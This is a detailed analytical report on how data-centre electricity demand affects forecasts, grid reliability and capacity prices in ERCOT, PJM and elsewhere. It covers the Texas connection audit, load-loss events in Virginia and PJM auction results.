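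The IEA estimates that US data centres used 224 TWh of electricity in 2025. That already exceeds the 2030 demand in two of the four scenarios EPRI published in 2024. EPRI applied fixed annual growth rates to a base year, and the two lower rates, 3.7% and 5%, were far too low. By the IEA's figures, US data centre demand grew 22% in 2025 alone.

### Why the boom barely moved the 2030 figure

Between the IEA's reports of April 2025 and April 2026, technology companies sharply raised their spending plans and developers announced far more projects. Yet the IEA barely changed its central projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030. Spencer and Singh attribute this mainly to physical shortages, the tightest of which was in memory chips.

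Analysts estimate that until late 2027, the industry can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year, however much customers are willing to pay. AI accelerators need this memory to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027.

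Packaging, the last stage of making a chip, helped limit chip production in 2025. In this stage the manufacturer encloses the silicon and provides for its power supply and cooling. Helium became another worry in 2026, because chip factories use it for cooling and have no good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war in the Middle East damaged its plants.

Finished servers then need a building with power, and waits for transformers and grid connections can delay that for years. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines developers are counting on.

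The IEA's projection also already allows for much of the spending boom, since it requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. If the companies that plan to spend $715 billion in 2026 spent the same amount every year, their total over that period would be $3.6 trillion. Some of that money will go on things other than data centres, and other companies build data centres too, but the comparison suggests that spending could match the IEA's projection by staying high, without continuing to rise rapidly.

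The IEA made the bigger change to its high case, called Lift-Off. In the 2025 report, this case had data centres' consumption tripling between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. The 2026 report cut the 2030 figure to 1,008 TWh. A case with slower adoption of AI gives 833 TWh, and one with greater efficiency gives 868 TWh.

That range looks narrow. If consumption kept growing at 2025's rate of 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, more than in the high case. In the central projection, growth slows to about 14% a year. The memory shortage can explain a slowdown in 2026 and 2027, but it may be over by 2028, and a transformer ordered in 2026 should arrive by 2029. Slow grid connections could still hold back growth in 2030. So could the shortage of gas turbines, since a turbine ordered in 2026 may not arrive until 2031. That shortage also makes it harder for developers to build their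 own gas plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. The November figure of roughly 1,000 TWh is about as high as April's Lift-Off case, although the two scenarios use different assumptions.

The IEA's cases for data centre electricity use in 2035 range from 942 TWh to 1,637 TWh. The difference of almost 700 TWh is more than all the world's data centres use today. Many of the power plants and lines that utilities are now planning will have been open for only a few years by 2035.

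## Connection requests that may never be built

To plan a substation, a utility has to know which sites will want power, so it starts from the connection requests that developers submit. In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), told a Texas senate committee that by June 2026 large customers had asked to connect about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centres. The data centre share is about four times the capacity that the IEA expects all US data centres to have in 2030.

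Most of the data centres requesting connections cannot be built on schedule. Planners have to guess which ones will be, and overestimating how many is expensive. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the cost of a single auction to data centres that did not yet exist.

### Why developers ask for more than they will build

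In June 2026, a company could join the Texas queue by filling out an information form, according to The Texas Tribune. Getting a confirmed connection can take years longer than building a data centre, so land that already has power can sell for far more than land without it.

Suppose a developer requests 200 MW for a site. It spends $2 million on studies and an option to buy the land. If the connection comes through, it can sell the site for $60 million more than it could otherwise. Both figures are assumptions. With a chance of success p, and in millions of dollars:

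expected gain = 60p − 2

The request is worth filing if the chance of success is above 3.3%. Now add the financial security that Texas requires for its first batch study, $50,000 per MW, which comes to $10 million for this site. If the developer loses that money when the project fails:

expected gain = 60p − 10(1 − p) − 2

| Chance of success | Expected gain, no deposit | Expected gain, $10 million deposit |
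|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | −$8.5 million |
| 10% | $4 million | −$5 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| 40% | $22 million | $16 million |

The deposit raises the break-even chance from 3.3% to about 17%. That deters the most speculative requests but leaves many that will probably fail. The deposit deters fewer requests when powered sites are scarce. If the connection added $200 million to the site's price, a 6% chance would be enough to break even. If the developer can withdraw early and get its money back, the deposit costs it little more than the interest.

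A company that fully intends to build also has a reason to file several requests. Suppose it wants one 200 MW data centre and asks four utilities, each with a 20% chance of delivering a connection. If the four outcomes are independent, its chance of getting at least one connection rises from 20% with a single request to 59% with four (1 − 0.8⁴). The utilities together then have 800 MW of requests from a company that will build at most 200 MW, and 118 MW on average.

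PJM's consultants at Charles River Associates distinguish true duplicates, where one project appears in the data twice, from cases where a developer pursues several sites before choosing one (Stover and Patria, 2026, *LAS Meeting*). Comparing lists will catch the duplicates, but alternative sites are harder to spot because each has its own land and plans, and the developer may not know yet which one it will use.

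Utilities have little reason to turn away weak requests. *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter to PJM's board from Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, points out that transmission owners earn a regulated return on what they build, while captive ratepayers bear the risk that the load never comes.

### Texas and the 368 GW forecast

Demand under study in the Texas queue rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the 11 months to October 2025, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. By April 2026 the queue stood at 445.8 GW, and ERCOT had received no studies for 321 GW of that. Another 93.7 GW was under review, and 22 GW had met the study requirements. Only 5.9 GW, about 1.3% of the total, was running, and another 3.2 GW was approved to start.

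ERCOT's rules required it to build its long-term forecast from figures utilities supplied. The April 2026 version put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, of which more than 250 GW was large loads. The record at the time was 85.5 GW, so the peak would have to more than quadruple in about six years. Texas set a new record in July 2026, but the audit figures below imply that it was still under 100 GW. Few people in the industry found the forecast credible, and ERCOT asked the state regulator to let it use a different number.

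ERCOT offered two ways to adjust its forecast. The first was to work out what share of the computing sites due to start by 1 March 2026 had actually done so, and use that realisation rate to scale down the rest of the forecast. The second was to count only the most mature projects in Batch Zero, the first of its new group studies. In June the regulator chose the second option, which ERCOT had also recommended.

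ERCOT sorts requests of 75 MW or more into three groups for this study. Base load has complete studies and gets its full request. Studied load goes into the batch, and ERCOT works out how much of it the grid can reliably serve. Everything else has to wait for a later batch. Developers also had to supply a dynamic model, which simulates how a site's equipment reacts to disturbances on the grid. Vegas gave the preliminary count as of 28 July:

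| Status | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, group still to be decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Left out, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The screening removed 59% of the requested power and let through about 204 GW. In June, ERCOT had predicted that roughly 100 GW or more would qualify. Based on these numbers, the new forecast would include 65 to 90 GW of large loads, depending on how ERCOT classifies the undecided projects. That range is much more plausible than 250 GW, but it could still be too high, because a fully studied project can fail to find a tenant, or too low, because a project without a study in 2026 could be running by 2032.

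The financial test is not very demanding either. The security of $50,000 per MW is about 0.1% of what the IEA estimates it costs to build and equip a data centre, $40 million to $50 million per MW. A lawyer for the regulator said in Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* that the security gives developers an incentive to "rightsize" their projects. That seems fair, since a developer that requests 500 MW but needs only 300 must now put up an extra $10 million.

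Contracts are better evidence of future demand than queue positions. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that one utility, AEP Texas, has contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030. Data centres account for 88% of that load, though AEP includes cryptocurrency miners in this category. These customers had to prove that they control their site, show that they can pay, and disclose overlapping requests. AEP still warns that the timing depends on whether the power is available.

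### The governor's audit

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered ERCOT to verify data centre projects before letting any of them advance. The same day, ERCOT suspended the classifications due on 7 August (*Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes*, 2026). The regulator excused the missed deadline on 20 August, and ERCOT then planned to send conditional classifications by the end of the month.

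The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026). Developers must show a lease, purchase agreement or similar proof of site control, and orders or delivery schedules for equipment that takes a long time to make. ERCOT staff also visit sites that are due to start soon. Projects that fail, or whose developers do not answer, lose their place in Batch Zero. An ERCOT vice president said ERCOT had planned much the same checks for later in the study and the governor's order brought them forward.

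ERCOT is also asking about water use and effects on neighbours. By mid-September, the survey extended to more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT hopes to file its reports by 10 December 2026. Until then, nobody outside ERCOT knows how much of the 200 GW has passed.

The order has already disrupted the schedule. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the order could cost projects up to $15 billion. Officials said the pause might also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast and reliability assessment, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

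### PJM's forecast and the trillion-dollar objection

PJM rebuilds its demand forecast every year. In September, utilities tell PJM which large loads they expect. PJM reviews the list during the autumn and publishes the forecast in January. The forecast directly affects bills because PJM uses it to decide how much capacity to buy.

In September 2025 the utilities asked PJM to add 32 GW to its forecast for the summer of 2028 and 60 GW for 2030, up from 19 GW and 33 GW in the previous forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel objected that the money for this did not exist. It argued that 32 GW, at about $30 billion per gigawatt, would need more than $1 trillion of investment within PJM alone, though those figures multiply to $960 billion. The four largest hyperscalers and OpenAI were together on track to spend $325 billion on data centres in the whole United States in 2025. The 60 GW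 requested for 2030 also exceeded the 50 GW of data centre growth that the US Department of Energy expected across the entire country by then.

The spending comparison is slightly out of date. Leading companies plan to invest $715 billion worldwide in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, although the earlier figure covered only the United States and fewer companies. But the cost per gigawatt also looks too low. At the IEA's more recent prices, 32 GW would cost $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion. The comparison with national forecasts does not depend on the spending or cost figures, and PJM's own staff reached a similar conclusion. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) found that national projections supported growth of up to about 30 GW in PJM between 2025 and 2030, half of what the utilities requested.

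PJM then applied rules to reduce the requests. It called a project firm if the developer had signed a binding commitment, such as a construction contract, and non-firm otherwise. It assumed that a data centre would use 70% of its requested capacity, unless the utility had evidence for another figure, and would take at least three years to reach full demand. In most zones it excluded non-firm projects before 2030 and counted them at half from then on, often with a further reduction to fit the national projections.

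Under these rules, a firm 1,000 MW request adds at most 700 MW to the forecast, phased in over three years or more. A non-firm request of the same size adds nothing in 2028 and at most 350 MW later.

PJM's January 2026 forecast lowered the expected 2028 summer peak by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%. PJM attributed the lower near-term figures to stricter vetting of large loads and to new economic and electric vehicle forecasts, according to Utility Dive. Large loads accounted for only about half of the reduction for summer 2026. PJM's board also called for state reviews and a check for duplicates in future forecasts. *Manual 19 Revisions for Load Forecast Adjustments* (Gledhill, 2026) set out these changes in February.

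PJM had planned an emergency purchase, which it calls a backstop procurement, of 6,800 MW of capacity outside its normal auctions. In autumn 2026 the utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said that PJM might need as little as 630 MW, 91% less than planned (Howland, 3 November 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

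The 630 MW is the low end of an outside estimate, and PJM has not yet published the forecast that would settle the figure. *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline* (Mooney, 2026) gives PJM's schedule, which put the final adjustments in November or December. Still, the episode shows that such purchases are very sensitive to the forecast. A shortfall is the small difference between two very large numbers, so lowering expected demand by a few percent can remove most of it.

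### How past forecasts have done

In May 2026 PJM published its first report comparing forecasts of large loads with what the utilities later measured. Four zones had usable data for the peak of July 2025:

| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| American Electric Power (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
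| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

Data centres used more power than PJM had expected, and Virginia accounts for nearly all of the difference. The figures are readings from operating sites, so at least part of the boom is real.

But the forecast dated from January 2025, about six months before the peak. By then a data centre due to draw power in July was already built, and the main uncertainty was how fast it would fill with servers. The disputed requests are for three to ten years ahead, and many are for sites where construction has not begun. PJM cannot yet test forecasts made that far ahead during the boom years. Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, also cautions that the older forecasts may include loads other than data centres. PJM intends to repeat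 the comparison every May, so it should become more useful as the forecasts get older.

### Delay or weak demand

The Jefferies analysts told clients that the January cut reflected "pushouts/delays, NOT weakness in demand". The forecast fits that reading. *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) puts the summer peak 4.6 GW lower in 2029 and 1.6 GW lower in 2031 than the previous year's forecast did, but 18.6 GW higher in 2040. If customers were losing interest, the forecast for later years should have fallen too.

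This evidence is weaker than it looks. PJM's rules count most non-firm projects as zero before 2030 and at half afterwards, which moves forecast load into later years even if no developer has changed its plans. The figure for 2040 is a projection that no customer has yet committed to.

The forecasting model that Stover and Patria presented to PJM in August 2026 assumes that when shortages of power, chips or materials delay a data centre's opening, part of its demand is permanently lost to better efficiency, slower adoption of AI or higher prices. Other projects move to another region or generate their own power. In PJM's forecast for 2031, American Electric Power's zone is down by 3.7 GW and Commonwealth Edison's is up by the same amount, which may reflect some movement. In all of these cases, a utility that has built for the original site is left with an unused substation.

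The best way to tell delay from weak demand would be to follow individual projects from one year's list to the next. A delayed developer moves its opening date but keeps its land, deposit and equipment orders, while one that has lost interest gives them up. PJM asks utilities for project details, but the public mostly sees totals by zone, in which a postponement and a cancellation look the same.

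Data centres that already have power also help show whether weak demand or a shortage of connections is holding back the rest. If they keep filling up as fast as forecast, the cause is probably a shortage of connections, and the July 2025 readings suggest that it is. If new sites started to draw much less power than their owners had contracted for, that would suggest weak demand, because grid delays could not explain it.

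Texas may provide a cleaner test in 2027, when ERCOT makes its offers to Batch Zero developers, unless the audit causes further delay. The offers will cover each year from 2028 to 2032 and include the cost of the connection and related upgrades. Developers that were only waiting for the grid should accept, so if many turn down power they spent years requesting, the grid was not what was stopping them.

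## How large computing loads strain a grid

Data centres can strain a grid by pushing peak demand above what power plants can supply, by disconnecting suddenly, or by changing their demand faster than the plants can adjust. Sudden disconnections have happened several times, and the largest removed about 3,800 MW of demand in Virginia in July 2026. Rapid swings in demand have happened too, but serious damage from them is still a theoretical risk. Shortages at peak demand are still mostly a forecast. None of the investigations described below traced a customer blackout to data centres.

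### Too little power at the peak

When demand rises above what the plants can produce, a grid operator uses its reserves, buys power from neighbours and calls on customers who have agreed to cut their use. If that isn't enough, it orders utilities to disconnect groups of customers in turn to avoid a much larger blackout. Planners estimate how often this will happen by simulating every hour of a future year many times, with different weather and plant outages.

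Suppose a grid has 12 plants of 1 GW each, each plant is out of action 5% of the time, and demand reaches 10 GW in 100 hours of the year. The grid runs short when three or more plants are out together. The probability of that is 2.0%, so planners expect about two hours of shortage a year. If data centres add 1 GW of demand, two failures are enough to cause a shortage, and the probability rises to 11.8%. This 10% increase in demand raises the expected shortage about sixfold, to almost 12 hours a year.

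The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) uses simulations of this kind to rate 23 areas. In NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), an area is at high risk if its expected shortages total more than 2.4 hours a year (one full day in ten years), if more than 0.002% of the energy its customers want would go unsupplied, or if it misses its own reliability target. Elevated risk starts at 0.1 hours of expected shortage a year.

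| Area | Shortage in 2027 (hours) | Shortage in 2029 (hours) | Reserve margin in 2029 | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 0.61 | 9.97 | 18.9% | 23.9% |
| MISO (much of the Midwest and part of the South) | 0.23 | 6.61 | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| ERCOT | 0.95 | 3.64 | 30.8% | 13.8% |
| New York | 0.00 | 0.03 | 23.6% | 15.0% |

In PJM, the expected shortfall for 2029 is 67,581 megawatt-hours over 9.97 hours, an average of 6.8 GW during those hours. Most of the risk falls on winter mornings and evenings, when equipment can freeze and gas supplies can fail while data centres keep running.

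Texas is at high risk of electricity shortages in 2029 even though its reserve margin is more than double the target. A reserve margin measures spare capacity at the peak hour, but the risk in Texas is greatest in winter cold and on evenings when solar output has dropped but demand hasn't. The margin calculation also relies on the new authority of ERCOT, the grid operator, to cut off large loads in an emergency.

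These figures rest on forecasts that utilities submitted in July 2025. NERC's forecast of ten-year growth in summer peak demand rose from 55 GW in its 2022 assessment to 224 GW in its 2025 assessment, mostly because of data centres. PJM and ERCOT have since revised their forecasts, and NERC acknowledges that lower forecasts would shrink the shortfalls. NERC also left out most of the power plants that PJM and MISO have fast-tracked for connection. It says MISO's fast-tracked plants would eliminate that area's reserve shortfall if they opened on time.

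In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, written for four environmental groups, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that the assessment is too pessimistic. They point out that NERC counts a new power plant only once it has a signed connection agreement, but counts data centres at an earlier stage. They also object that NERC leaves out imports without a firm contract when it calculates reserve margins, although MISO imported over 13 GW during Winter Storm Uri in 2021. Utilities' forecasts for 2030 include roughly 90 GW of data centre growth, but the reviewers cite an estimate that chip supply would allow only 65 GW.

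The criticism of the demand figures is convincing, given how far PJM's utilities have since lowered their requests. The argument about supply is weaker. Brooks and colleagues note that up to 85% of the generating projects that enter connection queues never connect. They allow for that and still find enough new capacity to remove most of the shortfalls, but only if permits and construction don't slip further.

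Old power plants also strain the grid. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports that the potential output lost because North American coal plants were unavailable rose by 39.8 TWh in 2025, while the loss from gas plants rose by 19.1 TWh. The combined increase of 58.9 TWh exceeds the roughly 40 TWh by which US data centres' consumption grew that year. The comparison is loose because an outage does little harm when demand is low, such as on a mild spring night.

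The outlook for the next few months is better than the one for 2029. WECC (2026), the reliability body for western North America, reports that every area had enough supply for normal conditions in summer 2026, but three faced elevated risk in extreme conditions. *Data center slowdown eases risks to summer grid* (Marshall, 2026) attributes part of the improvement to data centres using less power than expected. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that NERC puts no area at high risk for the winter of 2026–27, but puts Quebec, the Canadian Maritimes and parts of the US Southeast at elevated risk. FERC, the federal regulator, is somewhat more pessimistic. It found more generation than a year earlier but a smaller margin for error in extreme cold because of data centre demand, according to *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter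 cold* (The Times Leader, 2026).

Data centres can free up grid power quickly by running their backup generators. During a heatwave in early July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to do this to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Grid operators can ask the department for similar emergency authority this winter, which Skinner describes as a last resort.

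Dominion's large loads drew about 5.6 GW at the July 2025 peak, so moving half of that to backup power would free 2.8 GW, as much as several big gas plants produce. But some training centres don't have backup for their computers, and diesel generators eventually run out of fuel. The operator also has to move the sites in steps and reduce power plant output to match, because switching gigawatts of data centres to backup without warning causes problems for the grid.

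### Sudden disconnection

A short circuit on a power line, called a fault, lowers the voltage in the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Most customers notice a flicker at worst. In a data centre, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to batteries almost at once so that they keep running.

If many sites do this at the same time, the grid loses a large block of demand and its frequency rises. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

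NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs such an event on 10 July 2024, which PJM places in Dominion's territory in Virginia. At 7 p.m. a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Most faults are brief, so breakers switch a line back on automatically after a pause. This fault was permanent, and every attempt to restore the line short-circuited it again:

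| Time since first dip | Cause | Length of dip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Arrester fails | 42 milliseconds |
| 0.5 seconds | Both ends of the line switch back on | 66 milliseconds |
| 15.9 seconds | One end tries again | 58 milliseconds |
| 21.3 seconds | The other end tries again | 50 milliseconds |
| 76.2 seconds | One end makes its last attempt | 66 milliseconds |
| 81.7 seconds | The other end makes its last attempt | 59 milliseconds |

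In each dip the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centres, left the grid, including about 1,260 MW at the third dip. Many of the sites had a control that switches the site to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand, so the load stayed off the grid for hours. The control and the breakers each worked as designed, but nobody had designed them to work together.

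The type of UPS also mattered. A battery-based system normally returns its load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. A diesel rotary system carries the load with a spinning flywheel while an engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back manually.

The frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles per second and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support the voltage when demand is high. NERC concluded that neither rise had endangered the grid.

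Dominion's area lost about another 1,500 MW of demand on 17 February 2025. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM turned down power plants and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the standards allow. It reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

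The second wave is the most worrying part of the 2026 event. In 2024 the data centres reacted to faults on the line, but in 2026 some reacted to other data centres disconnecting. Frequency is less of a concern than voltage for now. If losing 1,500 MW of load raised the frequency by 0.047 cycles per second, losing 3,800 MW would raise it by about 0.12 under the same conditions, which is still small. The whole eastern grid shares a change in frequency, but a voltage rise is concentrated near the lost load, where there may be thousands more megawatts of data centres with similar settings.

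In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, explains why data centres have similar settings. Operators set their equipment to switch to batteries early because running on batteries briefly costs nothing, while losing a rack of servers is expensive. They then copied the same designs from campus to campus. Each setting made sense when data centres were too small to affect the grid.

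Texas has had similar problems. It lost about 1,500 MW of load of various kinds when faulty protection equipment kept the voltage in West Texas low for an extended period. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) also describes cryptocurrency mines dropping load during ordinary faults.

### Making data centres stay connected

The main remedy is a ride-through standard, which specifies how deep and how long a voltage dip a site must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. Wind and solar farms became subject to similar standards after their electronics disconnected too quickly. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019, and mandatory standards followed.

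Regulators are moving faster on data centres. Texas regulators approved ride-through rules on 9 July 2026, which took effect on 1 August. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. Those standards will not set a minimum for ride-through, which PJM expects in 2027. NERC's reliability standards do not yet apply to data centres, but its draft criteria would cover sites with as little as 20 MW of connected load.

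For now, planners have to guess how data centres will respond to voltage dips. If they don't know a site's settings, ERCOT tells them to assume that it disconnects when voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and doesn't reconnect. In Virginia in 2024, most of the lost load stayed on the grid until the third dip, whereas under ERCOT's assumption every affected site would have disconnected permanently at the first. Some data centres are therefore more robust than the models assume, and their owners could benefit from proving it.

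Removing the controls that count voltage dips, or coordinating them with the breakers, might have prevented most of the 2024 loss. According to POWER Magazine's commentary, some other changes need new designs that take years to introduce, and some existing equipment can't ride through a deep dip. Data centres also need to reconnect gradually, because several gigawatts of demand returning at once would leave the grid short of power.

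### Rapid swings

The chips running a training job compute at the same time, then exchange results, and those that finish early wait for the others. They draw a lot of power while computing and little while waiting, and the cycle can repeat every few seconds or faster. According to the IEA, server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. For 1 GW of servers, that is like a 500 MW power plant switching on and off.

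Meta trained a model on up to 16,000 H100 chips, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). When all the chips paused to save a checkpoint or wait for one another, or when a job started or stopped, the site's power demand changed by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) that similar swings could damage grid equipment if they occurred at certain frequencies.

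The frequency matters because of resonance. Groups of generators naturally swing against one another, typically less than once or twice a second, and turbine shafts twist back and forth at higher frequencies. A load that pushes in time with one of these movements makes it grow, as with a child on a swing. In a simple model, the build-up depends on the damping ratio ζ, a measure of how quickly the movement dies away:

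amplification at resonance = 1 / (2ζ)

When a data centre's power use swings at one of the grid's natural frequencies, the resulting oscillation grows larger than a steady change in load of the same size would produce. It grows to ten times that size with a damping ratio of 5%, and to 25 times with a ratio of 2%. A swing of a few tens of megawatts at a natural frequency can therefore matter more than a much larger one at a harmless frequency, so a limit on megawatts alone won't prevent the problem.

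In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert after data centres unexpectedly dropped load or their demand oscillated rapidly, according to Utility Dive. A broken turbine shaft or a blackout caused by AI training is still hypothetical.

Batteries can smooth the swings by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they compute. They need a lot of power but very little energy. Suppose a site alternates between 1,000 MW for a second and 500 MW for a second. To keep the grid's supply at a constant 750 MW, the battery has to deliver 250 MW for one second at a time:

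250 MW × 1 second = 250 megajoules, or about 70 kWh.

That is roughly the capacity of one electric car's battery, although no car battery could deliver it in a second. The drop in demand when a job crashes is harder to smooth. If the site's demand falls by 500 MW and the operator wants to spread the decline on the grid evenly over ten minutes, the batteries have to absorb about 42 megawatt-hours, 600 times as much. The IEA thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

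Software can also give waiting chips extra calculations so that their power doesn't fall. This needs no new equipment but wastes electricity. If the same site kept its power at or above 900 MW, its average would rise from 750 to 950 MW, an increase of 27%. Choukse and colleagues also describe controls built into Nvidia's newer chips, which set a minimum power and limit how fast it can change. They recommend combining the methods, which makes sense because chips can handle the first fraction of a second and batteries the rest.

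### Local limits outside the United States

A country can have enough power plants and still be unable to supply a new data centre, because lines and transformers overheat if they carry too much current. In Europe and Asia, governments and grid companies have often responded by restricting connections.

Ireland went furthest in restricting new data centres. In 2021 its regulator told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data centre was in a constrained area, whether it could bring its own generation, and whether it could cut its demand when asked. The grid operator EirGrid then almost entirely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. A December 2025 policy allows new connections again, but sites must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match their full demand. They must also obtain new Irish renewable power equal to at least 80% of their annual use.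 These rules address shortages at peak demand, but they don't stop a site from disconnecting during a voltage dip.

The Dutch municipalities of Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres for a year in 2019, and the national government later confined the largest ones to two areas in the north. By 2025, more than 10,000 Dutch businesses were waiting for a new or bigger grid connection. Data centres are only one cause of that queue, since industry and transport are switching to electricity at the same time.

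Singapore, which has little land and few energy sources of its own, paused new data centres in 2019. In 2023 it chose four projects totalling only about 80 MW. South Korea has taken a less drastic approach, and since 2024 has required new users of 10 MW or more to undergo a grid impact assessment.

In Great Britain, the queue of large users waiting to connect to the transmission network grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the regulator, Ofgem. That is nearly three times the country's peak demand. Much of the queue is speculative, but west London has had a real shortage of capacity. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that new housing in three boroughs might have to wait until 2035 for electricity, partly because data centres had reserved much of the local capacity. This caused no blackouts, but it had already delayed connections for new homes by the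 time grid companies found room for smaller developments.

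## Capacity auctions, wholesale prices and household bills

Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills long before a grid runs short of power. In PJM, the price of generating capacity rose ninefold from one auction to the next, and PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Yet some national US studies find that data centres have lowered average electricity prices. These findings can both be right because they cover different years and different kinds of market.

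### How the auction sets a price

In PJM's capacity auction, the owner of each power plant offers megawatts for a future year and sets the lowest price it will accept, in dollars per megawatt per day. Owners earn money separately for the electricity their plants generate. Customers who agree to cut their use on request can also make offers. PJM counts only the megawatts it can rely on when the grid is under strain, and calls these accredited capacity.

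As in the wholesale energy market, the most expensive offer that PJM needs sets the price for every offer it accepts. PJM aims to cover its forecast peak plus a reserve margin, but it buys a little more when capacity is cheap and a little less when it is expensive.

Most of the plants already exist and would stay open for a modest payment, so their offers are low. Once the auction has used those up, the next offers cost far more. Suppose owners offer 100 GW at $50 or less, and the next gigawatt at $250:

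100,000 MW × $50 × 365 days = $1.8 billion

101,000 MW × $250 × 365 days = $9.2 billion

One percent more demand makes the total payment five times as large. The plants that supply the extra gigawatt receive only $91 million of the increase, and the other $7.3 billion goes to plants that would have been available for $50 anyway. If data centres caused the extra demand, they would pay $91 million for their own gigawatt, and other customers would pay the $7.3 billion.

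### PJM's last five auctions

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of its main annual auctions. Each year runs from June to May, and the totals reflect higher prices in some zones. The last column shows the market monitor's estimates of how much data centres added.

| Year of delivery | Price per MW-day | Reserve margin (target) | Total | Due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
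| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% (17.7%) | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% (17.8%) | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.9% (18.6%) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 14.9% (20.0%) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 14.7% (20.0%) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The price jumped in the 2025/26 auction although the reserve margin fell by only about two percentage points. In the previous auction, plants and customers had offered 8.5 GW more than PJM bought. In the 2025/26 auction they offered only 1 GW more, so PJM had reached the steep part of the curve.

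For the latest auction, held in July 2026, the total is:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion

The last three prices are all at a cap that PJM agreed with the governor of Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro. The agreement also set a floor, now $175. When PJM reran the latest auction without the cap and floor, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more and received only 77 MW of extra capacity, because owners had almost nothing left to sell.

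The cap therefore appears to be a good deal for customers, at least for 2028/29. PJM cautions that plant owners might have made different offers without it, and that a low cap can discourage investment. If investors expect a cap whenever supply is short, they have less reason to build the plants that would end the shortage.

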